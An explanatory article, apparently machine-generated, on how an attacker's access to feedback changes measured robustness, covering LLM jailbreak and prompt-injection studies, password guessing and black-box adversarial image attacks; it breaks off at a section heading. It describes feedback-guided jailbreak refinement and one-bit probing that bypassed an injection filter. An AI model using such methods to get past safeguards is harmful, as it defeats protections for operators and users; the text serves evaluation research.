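# How an attacker's access to feedback changes the measured robustness of AI systems

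## What an attacker can see, and why it changes a robustness score

A robustness test measures how well an AI system withstands people who try to make it misbehave. The testers choose a set of harmful goals, attack the system in pursuit of each one, and report how often the attacks fail. This score depends on the system and on the attacker the testers assume, including the attacker's number of tries, computing power, and knowledge of the system's design. Feedback, which is what the attacker sees after each failed try, can also change the score a lot.

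Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used one large language model (a program that reads and writes text) to pursue 7,826 harmful goals against another, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In one run, the attacking model rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without having seen any reply from Fable 5, and reached 33 goals (0.42%). In another run, it received a score for each reply, dropped the prompts that scored badly and developed the ones that scored better, and reached 393 goals (5.02%). Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different vendor, agreed that the answer was harmful.

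Fable 5 resisted 99.58% of the goals of an attacker who sends a prepared message without seeing the answer, and 94.98% of the goals of an attacker who can read the answers. Both scores are correct, and they correspond to attack success rates of 0.42% and 5.02%. The gap between the two rates varies by model. The same attacks succeeded on 3.00% and 8.52% of goals against Claude Opus 4.8, and on 7.63% and 8.75% against Fable 5.1. A test without feedback would have come close to the feedback-guided success rate for Fable 5.1 but underestimated it by a factor of about twelve for Fable 5.

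### The terms of a test

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and what they can see. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The query budget is the number of attempts the attacker may make on the target. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches within that budget, and one minus this is the attack resistance rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks when the usual figure is a share of goals. In Franco's study, for example, the static attacks, which were fixed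 before the test and used unchanged on every target, presented each goal in six disguises, such as ciphers and role-play. Seventeen of the 46,956 static attempts on Fable 5 worked, or 0.04%. Counted by goal, the rate could be as high as 17 in 7,826, or 0.22%, if every success reached a different goal.

An attack is blind if the attacker chooses it without having seen any reply from the target. Static attacks are blind, but a blind attacker may also write a new attack for each goal, as in the persuasion run. In a feedback-guided attack, the attacker uses earlier replies to choose the next attempt.

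Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a user help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that refusal is often the right answer to a jailbreak, whereas an assistant that meets a prompt injection should ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's job. Operators may add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful requests or answers.

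### What comes back after an attempt

The feedback channel is everything the attacker learns from the target after an attempt. The channels below run roughly from poorest to richest.

| Channel | What the attacker receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No reply | A malicious file sent to a victim whose virus scanner the attacker cannot query |
| One bit | Yes or no | A planted instruction to redirect a payment: the money arrives or it does not |
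| Label | One of several categories | An image classifier that names the object it sees |
| Score | A number, such as a confidence | An image service that attaches a confidence to its top few labels |
| Full text | The whole answer | A public chatbot |
| Visible reasoning | The answer and the written working behind it | A chatbot that displays its intermediate steps |
| Gradients | The effect of every small change to the input | A model whose files the attacker has downloaded |

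A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic, so anyone who has the network's internal numbers can calculate which way and how strongly a small change to each part of the input would push the output. Together, these values are called the gradient. An attacker can use it to work out which pixels to darken to fool an image classifier, instead of guessing. Calculating the gradient requires white-box access, which means seeing the model's internals. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's replies.

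The middle of the ranking has no strict order. An attacker learns less from a single confidence figure than from a page of text, but more from a probability for every possible next word than from the finished text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates black-box attackers who see such scores from those who see only the output. For image classifiers, *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, uses a clearer ranking: no queries, the label, the top few scores and all the scores.

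A system can also leak information unintentionally through side channels, such as its response time or power use. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) concerns attackers who share a reprogrammable chip with a victim's AI model and infer information about its inputs from its power use. A threat model that lists only the system's official reply omits side channels.

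An attacker who gets no feedback from the target may still learn from a surrogate, which is a system the attacker controls that stands in for the target. A transfer attack is one that the attacker develops on one system and then uses on another. If the attacker has a copy of the target itself, such as a filter that anyone can download, withholding the target's feedback gives little protection, because the attacker can get the same feedback by testing the attack on the copy before the real attempt.

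### Four things that change together

When testers move from a blind attack to a feedback-guided one, they usually also allow more attempts, and they often give the attacker more knowledge of the system's design and more computing power. Each of these changes can raise the success rate on its own.

Attempts are the easiest to underrate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

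$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works out the case of $p = 1\%$, where the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, even though the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Real models show the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary a great deal. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The team says many of the requests were not very harmful, so the 83% means little by itself, but repetition alone brought the rate close to the 88% that other researchers had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model.

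The formula is easy to misapply to a success rate averaged over goals. A one-try success rate of 1% may mean that each try has a 1% chance of success on every goal, in which case 90 tries will reach about 60% of the goals. Or it may mean that the attack always succeeds on 1% of goals and never on the rest, in which case the rate after 90 tries is still 1%. A tester has to repeat attempts on the same goal to tell these cases apart.

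Query counts leave out the computation an attacker runs on their own machines. Suya and colleagues ran a transfer attack on an image classifier without querying the target. Running the attack longer on the surrogate models raised its success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%. Two attacks that receive the same number of replies can therefore use different amounts of resources. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about jailbreaks, where helper models and gradient calculations add to the resources used.

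In the power-consumption study, knowing the defence's design helped the attacker even without new feedback from the target. The defence distorts the leaked data by a fixed, public rule. At the strongest setting, one of the attacker's models reached 45.5% accuracy when trained on undistorted data and 56.5% when trained on data the attacker had distorted by the same rule. Security engineers normally assume the attacker knows the design, following Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a defender may keep a replaceable key secret but should not count on hiding the method. Carlini and colleagues hold AI defences to that standard even when the attacker has only black-box access.

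Isolating the effect of feedback requires holding the other three steady. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, holds attempts steady by giving both versions of its attacker ten rounds, but lets only one use strategies drawn from earlier failures. In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), restoring feedback raised attack success from 29.57% to 38.75% under the same cap of three injections. In Franco's comparison, the feedback-guided run on Fable 5 had more attempts per goal as well as more information, because it explored a tree of prompts up to three rounds deep. The twelvefold gap therefore cannot be credited to feedback alone, although the run's successes usually came within the first one or two refinements, which suggests that extra attempts were not the whole explanation either.

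### Two senses of "adaptive"

Researchers say that a defence must face "adaptive" attacks, but they use the word in two senses. For Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. Such an attacker might never read a reply. For He and colleagues, the adaptive attacker plants an injection, watches what the agent does and revises, while the static attacker never queries the target. Nasr and colleagues combine knowledge of the design with feedback and add a large computing budget. In the broad sense, an adaptive attack is one fitted to its target through knowledge of the design, the target's replies, or both.

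A jump from a "static" to an "adaptive" score can therefore have several causes, sometimes including a change in the test cases. He et al. averaged the success rate of the strongest attack on each of several defences of a small open model. The average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. They measured the static figure on 420 cases and, to reduce cost, the adaptive figure on 40 that they had picked as vulnerable. That choice may explain some of the rise.

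### Why more information cannot hurt the best attacker

Even without an experiment, we know that extra information cannot make an attacker's best attack worse. The attacker can ignore the information and use any attack that was available without it.

Appendix A of *CoER* has the formal version. Fix the defender, the tasks and the budgets. Let $\Pi_{\text{full}}$ be the set of attack policies (rules for choosing the next attempt) that may use all the feedback, and $\Pi_{\text{mask}}$ the set that may use only part of it. Then $\Pi_{\text{mask}} \subseteq \Pi_{\text{full}}$, and so

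$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{full}}} \Pr(\text{success}) \;\geq\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{mask}}} \Pr(\text{success}),$$

where "sup" is the highest success probability that policies in the set can reach or approach. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same inclusion for attackers who know something about the model. The sign allows equality. As Zhang and colleagues note, nothing here guarantees a gain to an attacker who has to learn how to use the feedback. The argument also depends on a fixed defender, and a system that changes its behaviour when it detects repeated queries is not one.

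Testers, however, run the attacks they have rather than the best possible ones, and among those, an attack that uses more feedback can do worse than one that uses less. Suya and colleagues built an attack that used the confidence of an image classifier's top label, and for most of a 100,000-query budget it did worse than an existing attack that saw only the label. *SecOPD* (2026) reports a starker case for Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Static attacks succeeded on 28.9% of examples and a basic adaptive attack on only 5.5%. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that adapting makes an attack weaker, but an attacker trained against the model succeeded on 94.0%.

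A real attacker whose sophisticated method fails can still try a simpler one, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend running many attacks and counting the best result for each test case. Carlini and colleagues add that if attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, the defence is probably distorting the gradients and the gradient attack needs to be fixed. Even with these precautions, and provided that the results are judged correctly, the measured success rate is only a lower bound on what the best attacker within the threat model could achieve, which makes the corresponding resistance rate an upper bound.

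### How much a yes or no can teach

The ordering argument gives a direction but no sizes. For the one-bit channel, information theory supplies an upper limit. Suppose the attacker expects a "yes" with probability $p$. A "yes" then carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information and a "no" carries $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

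At $p = 0.5$ this is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no reply can carry. At $p = 0.01$ it is 0.081 bits, and at $p = 0.001$ it is 0.011, so the attacker then needs about 88 replies to collect 1 bit. A "yes" is very informative when it is rare, but the attacker seldom gets one, and an expected "no" adds almost nothing. If the attacker knows that the target will always say no, the replies provide no information. Even $h(p)$ may overstate the useful information, since part of a reply can be irrelevant to what the attacker wants to know. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) counts only the relevant part.

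One-bit feedback therefore helps an attacker most when attacks on the target sometimes succeed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees only whether a planted instruction worked. One outcome cannot show whether an injection is reliable or just lucky, so the attacker tries each candidate on several user tasks and counts the successes. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every static attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0% of these attacks, though the attacker also had a strong language model to write the candidates.

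An attacker who sees only "blocked" can't tell which of two blocked inputs came closer to getting through. If the filter also reports that it was 97% sure about one and 60% sure about the other, the attacker knows to develop the second. Results from Suya and colleagues on image classifiers suggest how much this helps. With 10,000 queries, the best attack that used only labels succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost always.

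## Password guessing: limited attempts, stolen hashes and leaked characters

A login page gives one bit of feedback by accepting or refusing a password. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* traces research on password guessing back to 1979, when Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recovered 84% of the passwords in a set of 3,000. The success of password guessing is unusually easy to measure because each guess is right or wrong, without a panel of judges having to decide, and attempts are easy to count.

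### Online and offline guessing

In online guessing, the attacker submits each guess to the real login page, so the site's operator can see and limit the guesses. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US standards agency NIST, requires a site to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. NIST describes this limit as a balance between the chance of a lucky guess and the trouble of recovering locked accounts. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

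NIST recommends that sites disregard earlier failures once the owner logs in successfully, so the limit of 100 is not a lifetime total. An account whose owner logs in daily could receive 99 wrong guesses a day, or about 36,000 a year. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker from spreading guesses over many accounts. *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* (Herley and Schechter, 2019) points out that at a provider with hundreds of millions of accounts, an attacker can send millions or even billions of guesses without reaching the limit on any one account. In Bonneau's data on 69,301,337 Yahoo users, 1.08% had the most popular password. Trying that password once on each account would have opened about 750,000 accounts and left a single failure on each of the others.

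Offline guessing starts when an attacker steals a site's password file. On a well-run site, this file contains a hash of each password rather than the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The attacker cannot read the passwords in the file, but can hash a guess and check for a match in the same way.

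An attacker who has stolen password hashes still learns only whether each guess is right or wrong. But the guessing runs on the attacker's own computers, so nobody can notice it or lock the account. According to the blog Ride the Lightning, a password has to withstand about 1 million guesses to survive an online attack and about 100 trillion, or 100 million times as many, to survive an offline one.

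Between those two figures, extra strength adds almost no protection. A password that takes 10 million guesses to find and one that takes 10 billion are both safe from online guessing but not from offline guessing. *Pushing on String*, an article on password policy, calls this the "don't care" region. How much a site should worry about the offline figure depends on how often thieves steal the password file. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, in *An Administrator’s Guide to Internet Password Research*, found that offline attacks occur in much more limited circumstances than people generally believe, and in only a minority of the breaches reported in the period before they wrote.

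Most defences for a stolen password file reduce the number of guesses the thief can make. NIST asks sites to use a hash function that is as slow as they can tolerate, so that each guess takes more computation. It also requires a salt, a random value that the site mixes into each password before hashing. Salts force the thief to hash each guess separately for every account. They also remove some information from the file. Without salts, users with the same password have the same hash, so the thief can see which passwords are popular before making any guesses.

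NIST also recommends that sites hash each stored hash again with a secret key and keep the key elsewhere, such as in a dedicated hardware module. A thief who has the file but not the key cannot check guesses against it, so the file alone provides no feedback.

### Learning one character at a time

TENEX, an operating system of the early 1970s, had a flaw that gave attackers better feedback without giving them more attempts. Butler Lampson's 1983 paper *Hints for Computer System Design* made the flaw well known. TENEX checked a password one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong one. It divided memory into blocks called pages, and a program that accessed an unavailable page caused a page fault. The system's original description, *TENEX*, lists a nonexistent page among the causes of these faults.

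A user could place a guess in memory so that it ran up to the edge of a page with nothing after it. If the last character before the edge was wrong, TENEX stopped there and reported a bad password. If it was right, TENEX tried to read the next character beyond the page and caused a fault. This fault was a side channel that showed the user the guess was right so far.

Take a random password of 8 characters from the 95 that a keyboard can print. Without the leak, the number of possible passwords is

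$$95^8 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{15}.$$

With the leak, the attacker needs at most 95 guesses for each position:

$$95 \times 8 = 760.$$

The averages are about half of these, or 3.3 quadrillion guesses against 384.

The leak let the attacker get more information from each reply by guessing one character at a time. The channel was no wider, since each reply was still either a fault or a refusal. A guess at the whole password is almost certain to be wrong, so by the formula for $h(p)$ its reply carries about $8 \times 10^{-15}$ bits on average. A guess at the first character has a 1 in 95 chance of being right, so its reply carries about 0.08 bits on average.

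Bonneau explains why Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is a poor measure of password strength. Entropy corresponds to the average number of questions of the form "is the password in this set?" needed to identify the password, which is about 53 for the random 8-character password. A login page lets an attacker ask only "is it exactly this one?", which is far less useful. The TENEX fault let an attacker ask about one kind of set, the passwords that begin with certain characters, and this was enough to reduce the number of guesses needed to hundreds.

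An attempt limit would have helped, though less than it helps against ordinary guessing. If TENEX had counted every probe as a failure and locked the account at 100, the attacker would have learned about two characters on average. If the count reset whenever the owner logged in, the attacker could continue from the characters already learned. Eight rounds of 99 guesses would then be enough to find the whole password, whereas eight rounds of ordinary guessing would rule out only 792 of the 6.6 quadrillion candidates.

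Hashing prevents this leak. A guess with seven of its eight characters right produces a hash that looks nothing like the stored one, so the system has no partial match to reveal.

### Learning across accounts

Without such a leak, feedback does little to help an attacker who is guessing the password to one account and already knows how common every password is. A failed guess rules out one candidate and leaves the rest in the same order. The attacker's best strategy is to try passwords in a fixed order, from most to least common, and use the replies only to know when to stop.

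Real attackers do not know exactly how popular each password is on the site they are attacking, but the replies to their guesses can help them estimate it. Users of one site tend to choose similar passwords, so a success on one account is evidence about the others. *Multi-armed bandit approach to password guessing* (Murray and Malone, 2020) presents an attack based on this idea. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has to divide coins between finding out which of several slot machines pays best and playing that machine. In the attack, each machine corresponds to a dictionary, which is a list of passwords from an earlier leak with the frequency of each.

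The method supposes that the target's users drew their passwords from $n$ dictionaries in unknown proportions $q_1, \dots, q_n$. If $p_i(k)$ is the frequency of password $k$ in dictionary $i$, then the chance that a random user chose $k$ is

$$Q_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, p_i(k).$$

The attacker tries a password on every account and counts how many it opens. The method finds the proportions that make all the counts so far most likely, recalculates $Q_k$ for every remaining password, and tries the one with the highest value next. Because each guess goes to thousands of accounts, the one-bit replies add up to a fairly precise count. In one test on 1,000 users of the German dating site Flirtlife, the method attributed most of the sample to the Flirtlife dictionary after a single guess, "123456", which appears in every dictionary but at different frequencies.

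On 10,000 simulated users whose passwords came from three of the dictionaries, the learning attack opened 795 accounts in 100 guesses. Perfect ordering would have opened 870. This was an easy test because the mixture matched the attack's assumptions exactly. Murray's thesis, *Improving Authentication for Users via Better Understanding of Password Use and Abuse*, tests the attack on real leaks. The largest was from RockYou, a maker of social-network applications that lost 32 million passwords in 2009. On that leak, the attack opened 945,371 accounts in 100 guesses, compared with 804,731 for the best single dictionary and 781,164 for picking a dictionary at random for each guess. Perfect ordering would have opened 1,483,668.

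The learning attack therefore compromised 21% more accounts than choosing dictionaries at random and 17% more than using the best fixed dictionary. Some of that gain may not come from feedback, because the learning attack also combines the frequencies from all four dictionaries. A blind attacker could combine them too, by weighting each dictionary equally, and that attack would be a better control than picking dictionaries at random.

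On a leak of 453,492 Yahoo passwords, the learning method opened 8,812 accounts in 100 guesses, fewer than an attacker would have opened by simply working down the RockYou list. The method did not rank RockYou first until guess 60, so it used many of its guesses finding out which list to use. An attacker with a good hunch could have used RockYou from the start.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of feedback in *KAPG*. They ran the same guessing model twice with the same number of guesses, and in one run they let it update itself using the passwords it had already cracked. The update gave more weight to passwords cracked early, which they reasoned reveal more about users' habits. The table gives the number of passwords cracked in RockYou and in CSDN, a Chinese forum for programmers.

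| Guesses | RockYou, no feedback | RockYou, feedback | CSDN, no feedback | CSDN, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,031 | 3,708 | 14,855 | 14,863 |
| 100 | 6,899 | 7,341 | 22,849 | 25,759 |
| 10,000 | 29,927 | 29,841 | 31,000 | 32,696 |
| 10 billion | 150,435 | 150,743 | 117,868 | 118,763 |

The largest gains from feedback are 22.3% for RockYou at 10 guesses and 12.7% for CSDN at 100. By 10 billion guesses, both gains are under 1%, and at 10,000 guesses on RockYou, feedback made the attack slightly worse. The 22.3% gain is fragile because replacing one or two of the ten guesses with more popular passwords could account for all of it. The general pattern still makes sense, because feedback mostly changes the order of the guesses, which matters less when the attacker can make many of them.

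That would suggest that learning is useful online and nearly pointless offline, but the results of Pasquini, Gangwal and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Password Guessing via Representation Learning*, complicate the picture. They trained a neural network on RockYou passwords to arrange possible passwords in an abstract space, with similar ones close together. Their attack begins by sampling from the whole space. Once it has cracked a set share of the target's passwords, it samples near those instead. (If it started to adapt at the first success, it could get stuck in one small region.)

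At budgets of around a billion guesses or more, the attack with feedback cracked up to 10% more LinkedIn passwords than the same network without feedback, and up to five times as many passwords from Zomato, a restaurant site. About 40% of the Zomato set consisted of random six-character strings, which a network trained on human choices would rarely produce. By the time the attack began to adapt, it had cracked enough passwords to direct its guesses toward these strings.

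How much feedback helps thus depends heavily on how wrong the attacker was at the start, and good information before the attack can replace it. Yang and colleagues' models had already learned from CSDN and RockYou passwords, so they had little left to learn from feedback. On LinkedIn, where Pasquini and colleagues saw no strong peculiarity, two existing guessers that ignored feedback beat their adaptive one. In *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (2023), a model configured in advance from auxiliary data, such as users' email addresses, outperformed a dictionary attack that learned from its successes.

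Bonneau's data give a rough upper limit on how much an attacker can gain by learning an ordinary population's favourite passwords. He compared 1,000 guesses from a list of the most popular passwords worldwide with 1,000 from a list made for each language group. For English speakers, the worldwide list opened 7.9% of accounts and their own list opened 8.0%. The difference was largest for Portuguese speakers, at 5.1% against 11.1%. An attacker who learned everything about a group's favourite passwords would therefore have opened at most about 2.2 times as many accounts as one who learned nothing. The gain for Zomato is larger because many of its passwords were not chosen by people.

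### Strength against a named attacker

Since the same password can be safe from one attacker and hopeless against another, Bonneau defines strength separately for each. Number the passwords from most to least popular, with probabilities $p_1 \geq p_2 \geq \dots$, and suppose that the attacker knows this order. An attacker with a limit of $\beta$ guesses per account opens a share of accounts equal to

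$$\lambda_\beta = \sum_{i=1}^{\beta} p_i,$$

which he calls the success rate. An offline attacker has no fixed limit and may instead aim to open a share $\alpha$ of the accounts. The work factor, $\mu_\alpha$, is the length of the shortest list that achieves this:

$$\mu_\alpha = \min\Big\{\, j : \sum_{i=1}^{j} p_i \geq \alpha \Big\}.$$

The attacker can move on as soon as an account opens, so the average number of guesses per account is smaller than $\mu_\alpha$. Bonneau calls this average the guesswork:

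$$G_\alpha = (1-\lambda_{\mu_\alpha})\,\mu_\alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{\mu_\alpha} i\,p_i.$$

The first term covers the accounts that survive the whole list, and the second covers those that fall along the way.

To make the measures comparable, he converts each to bits, meaning the length of a random key that would resist the same attacker equally well. For the success rate, this is $\log_2(\beta/\lambda_\beta)$. Every measure gives the same figure for a truly random password, about 53 bits for 8 keyboard characters, but the figures differ for passwords that people choose.

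Bonneau collected his data over 48 hours in May 2011, with Yahoo's cooperation. A server hashed each password with a secret key that the researchers later destroyed, so they could count how many users shared a password but could never learn what it was.

| Attacker | Strength of the Yahoo passwords | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Online, 1 guess per account | 6.5 bits | Opens 1.08% of accounts |
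| Online, 10 guesses per account | 9.1 bits | Opens about 1.8% |
| Offline, wants a quarter of accounts | 17.6 bits | About 43,000 guesses per account |
| Offline, wants half of accounts | 21.6 bits | About 1.2 million guesses per account |

The last row is the least certain. In the sample, 42.5% of users had a password that nobody else used, so Bonneau had to fit a statistical model to estimate how well the rarer passwords would resist guessing.

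The difference between work factor and guesswork also shows how many guesses the one-bit reply saves. To open half the accounts, an attacker who sends the full list to every account needs about 2.1 million guesses per account. An attacker who sees the replies and stops after a success needs about 1.2 million on average. Both open the same accounts, but the feedback saves the second attacker over 40% of the guesses.

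All these figures assume an attacker who knows the popularity of every password. Bonneau chose this assumption because the alternative, running cracking software and reporting the results, measures the software as much as the passwords. He cites a team that re-attacked a set of MySpace passwords three years after the first analysis and was about a hundred times more efficient, just by choosing a better word list. *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength via Deep Learning* (2020) finds the same error in tests that leave guessing tools at their default settings, which make passwords look considerably stronger than they would be against experts, who adjust their guesses as they crack accounts.

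## Image classifiers attacked with gradients, scores, labels or nothing

An image classifier computes a score for every label it knows and outputs the label with the highest score. A slight change to the picture usually changes the scores slightly, so an attacker who can measure those changes can alter the picture a little at a time until the label changes. Password hashing prevents this kind of gradual search because a guesser can't tell whether a wrong password was close to the right one.

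If the altered picture still looks the same to a person, researchers call it an adversarial example. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that make up the original image, $y$ its correct label and $c(x)$ the classifier's answer. The attacker wants an image $x'$ such that

$$c(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \leq \epsilon.$$

The second condition prevents any single number from changing by more than $\epsilon$. A common limit is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Researchers usually report the accuracy under attack, meaning the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly.

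### How each kind of feedback guides the search

An attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong about $y$. The sign of the gradient shows whether to brighten or darken each point, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\Pi$ trims any change that exceeds the limit.

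An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the same slopes by experiment. If $s(x)$ is the score of interest and $e_i$ stands for a change to the $i$th number alone, then for a small $h$

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x+h e_i)-s(x-h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries for each number in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all, so one complete estimate takes 301,056 queries. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated 536,406 queries for a larger image and noted that a targeted attack may need hundreds of such estimates. They made the attack practical by updating a few numbers at a time and starting with the most important pixels.

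Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, saved far more queries by changing the whole image at once. Their estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[s(x+\sigma u_j)-s(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j,$$

where each $u_j$ is a random pattern covering the image and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The bracket measures how much higher the score is when the attacker adds the pattern than when the attacker subtracts it. Patterns that raise the score get a positive weight and patterns that lower it get a negative one. With enough patterns, the weighted average approaches the true gradient.

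Using few patterns makes the estimate noisy, but the attacker only needs a direction that tends to raise the score, even if it isn't the steepest. A complete targeted attack on a classifier that takes 299 by 299 pixel images used a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of what the number-by-number method needs to estimate a single gradient for an image of that size.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, which needs no gradients. The attacker recolours a randomly placed square, looks at the scores, and keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label has shrunk. Each trial takes one query and changes the pixels in the square by as much as the limit allows. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this method cut the average number of queries by a factor of 1.8 to 3 compared with the best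 recent attack of its kind.

If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker can start from a real photograph of the target class, which already gets the label the attacker wants but looks nothing like the original image. The label changes somewhere on the line between the two images. The attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. If the images differ by at most 200 brightness levels at any pixel, eight queries locate the boundary to within one level. Each reply is about equally likely to go either way, so it provides close to one bit of information.

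The distance to the boundary can then serve as a score. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) turns the label-only attack into an optimisation problem and solves it with random differences similar to those above. This needs far fewer queries than an earlier label-only attack, which *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) explains moved randomly from a picture of the target class toward the original. Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute score by adding random noise to an image many times and counting how often the target label came up.

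Their study directly compares three channels on one ImageNet classifier, using targeted attacks and a limit of 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1.

| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Every score | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Almost every attack eventually worked, and poorer feedback mainly made the attacks more expensive. One commercial image service at the time charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with every score, $113 with only the top score and $6,500 with labels alone. In a test that stopped at 20,000 queries, the classifier would have looked very weak against an attacker who saw every score and probably almost invulnerable against one who saw only labels.

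Each row uses a different algorithm, so the ratios depend on the methods as well as the channels. The label-only row also covers 100 images instead of 1,000. Label-only attacks have become more efficient since 2018, but partial feedback was already enough then to attack a real product. Ilyas and colleagues carried out a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned a short list of labels with confidence figures that did not add up to one.

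### Attacking without a reply

An attacker who gets no reply can still run a gradient attack on a surrogate and hope it transfers to the target. Success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that using the same architecture is not enough, since two networks trained from different random starting values can end up with quite different internal workings. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. Suya and colleagues succeeded in about 85% of targeted attacks, but under easier conditions. Their target was undefended, one of their four surrogates was a smaller model from the same family, and they allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

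Without replies from the target, an attacker also has trouble knowing when to stop. In those experiments, the altered images fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising for another 500 to 750 seconds of computing. Against a target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack kept improving on the surrogates. An attacker who could query the target would have noticed the peak. A blind attacker who relied on the surrogates would stop too early in the first case and too late in the second.

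An attack can succeed on some images without any feedback. The Square Attack starts with a random pattern, so its first query uses no information from the classifier. Suya and colleagues found that this first query already succeeded on about 35% of images in untargeted attacks on an undefended classifier. The attack's success on those images therefore can't be credited to feedback.

Resubmitting the same image to an ordinary classifier achieves nothing, because the classifier always gives the same answer. Extra attempts help only if the attacker varies the image or the classifier behaves randomly. Tramèr and colleagues found such randomness in a defence that drew random samples each time it classified an image. The defence mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until it was mislabelled.

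### A map of 164 attacks

Suya and colleagues classify the attacks in their survey by what the attacker has to know or be able to do, on four axes.

| Axis | Settings, from least to most useful for the attacker |
|---|---|
| Query access | No queries before the final attempt; interactive queries |
| Detail of feedback | The label; scores for the top few labels; every score |
| Quality of the attacker's data | No overlap with the target's training data; some; complete |
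| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful surrogate; enough |

The level of detail in the feedback matters only when the attacker can query the model, so the axes produce 24 combinations. The survey found no published attack for half of them. Only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for an attacker who sees the scores of the top few labels, although many commercial services return exactly this. The survey also found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only loosely resembles the target's, such as photographs from the internet. A classifier can therefore look robust in one of these settings because nobody has worked on attacks for that setting.

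The data axes matter because good preparation can replace much of the feedback. One team had reported that its attack, which used four surrogate models, needed an average of 1,242 queries, while the Square Attack, which used none, needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave the same surrogates to the Square Attack. Their version first tried images that had fooled the surrogates and queried further only when those failed. It still succeeded every time, and the average fell to 117 queries. All three attacks received the same kind of feedback, so the twentyfold reduction from the plain Square Attack came from knowledge the attacker had before the first query.

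### When the attack with more information did worse

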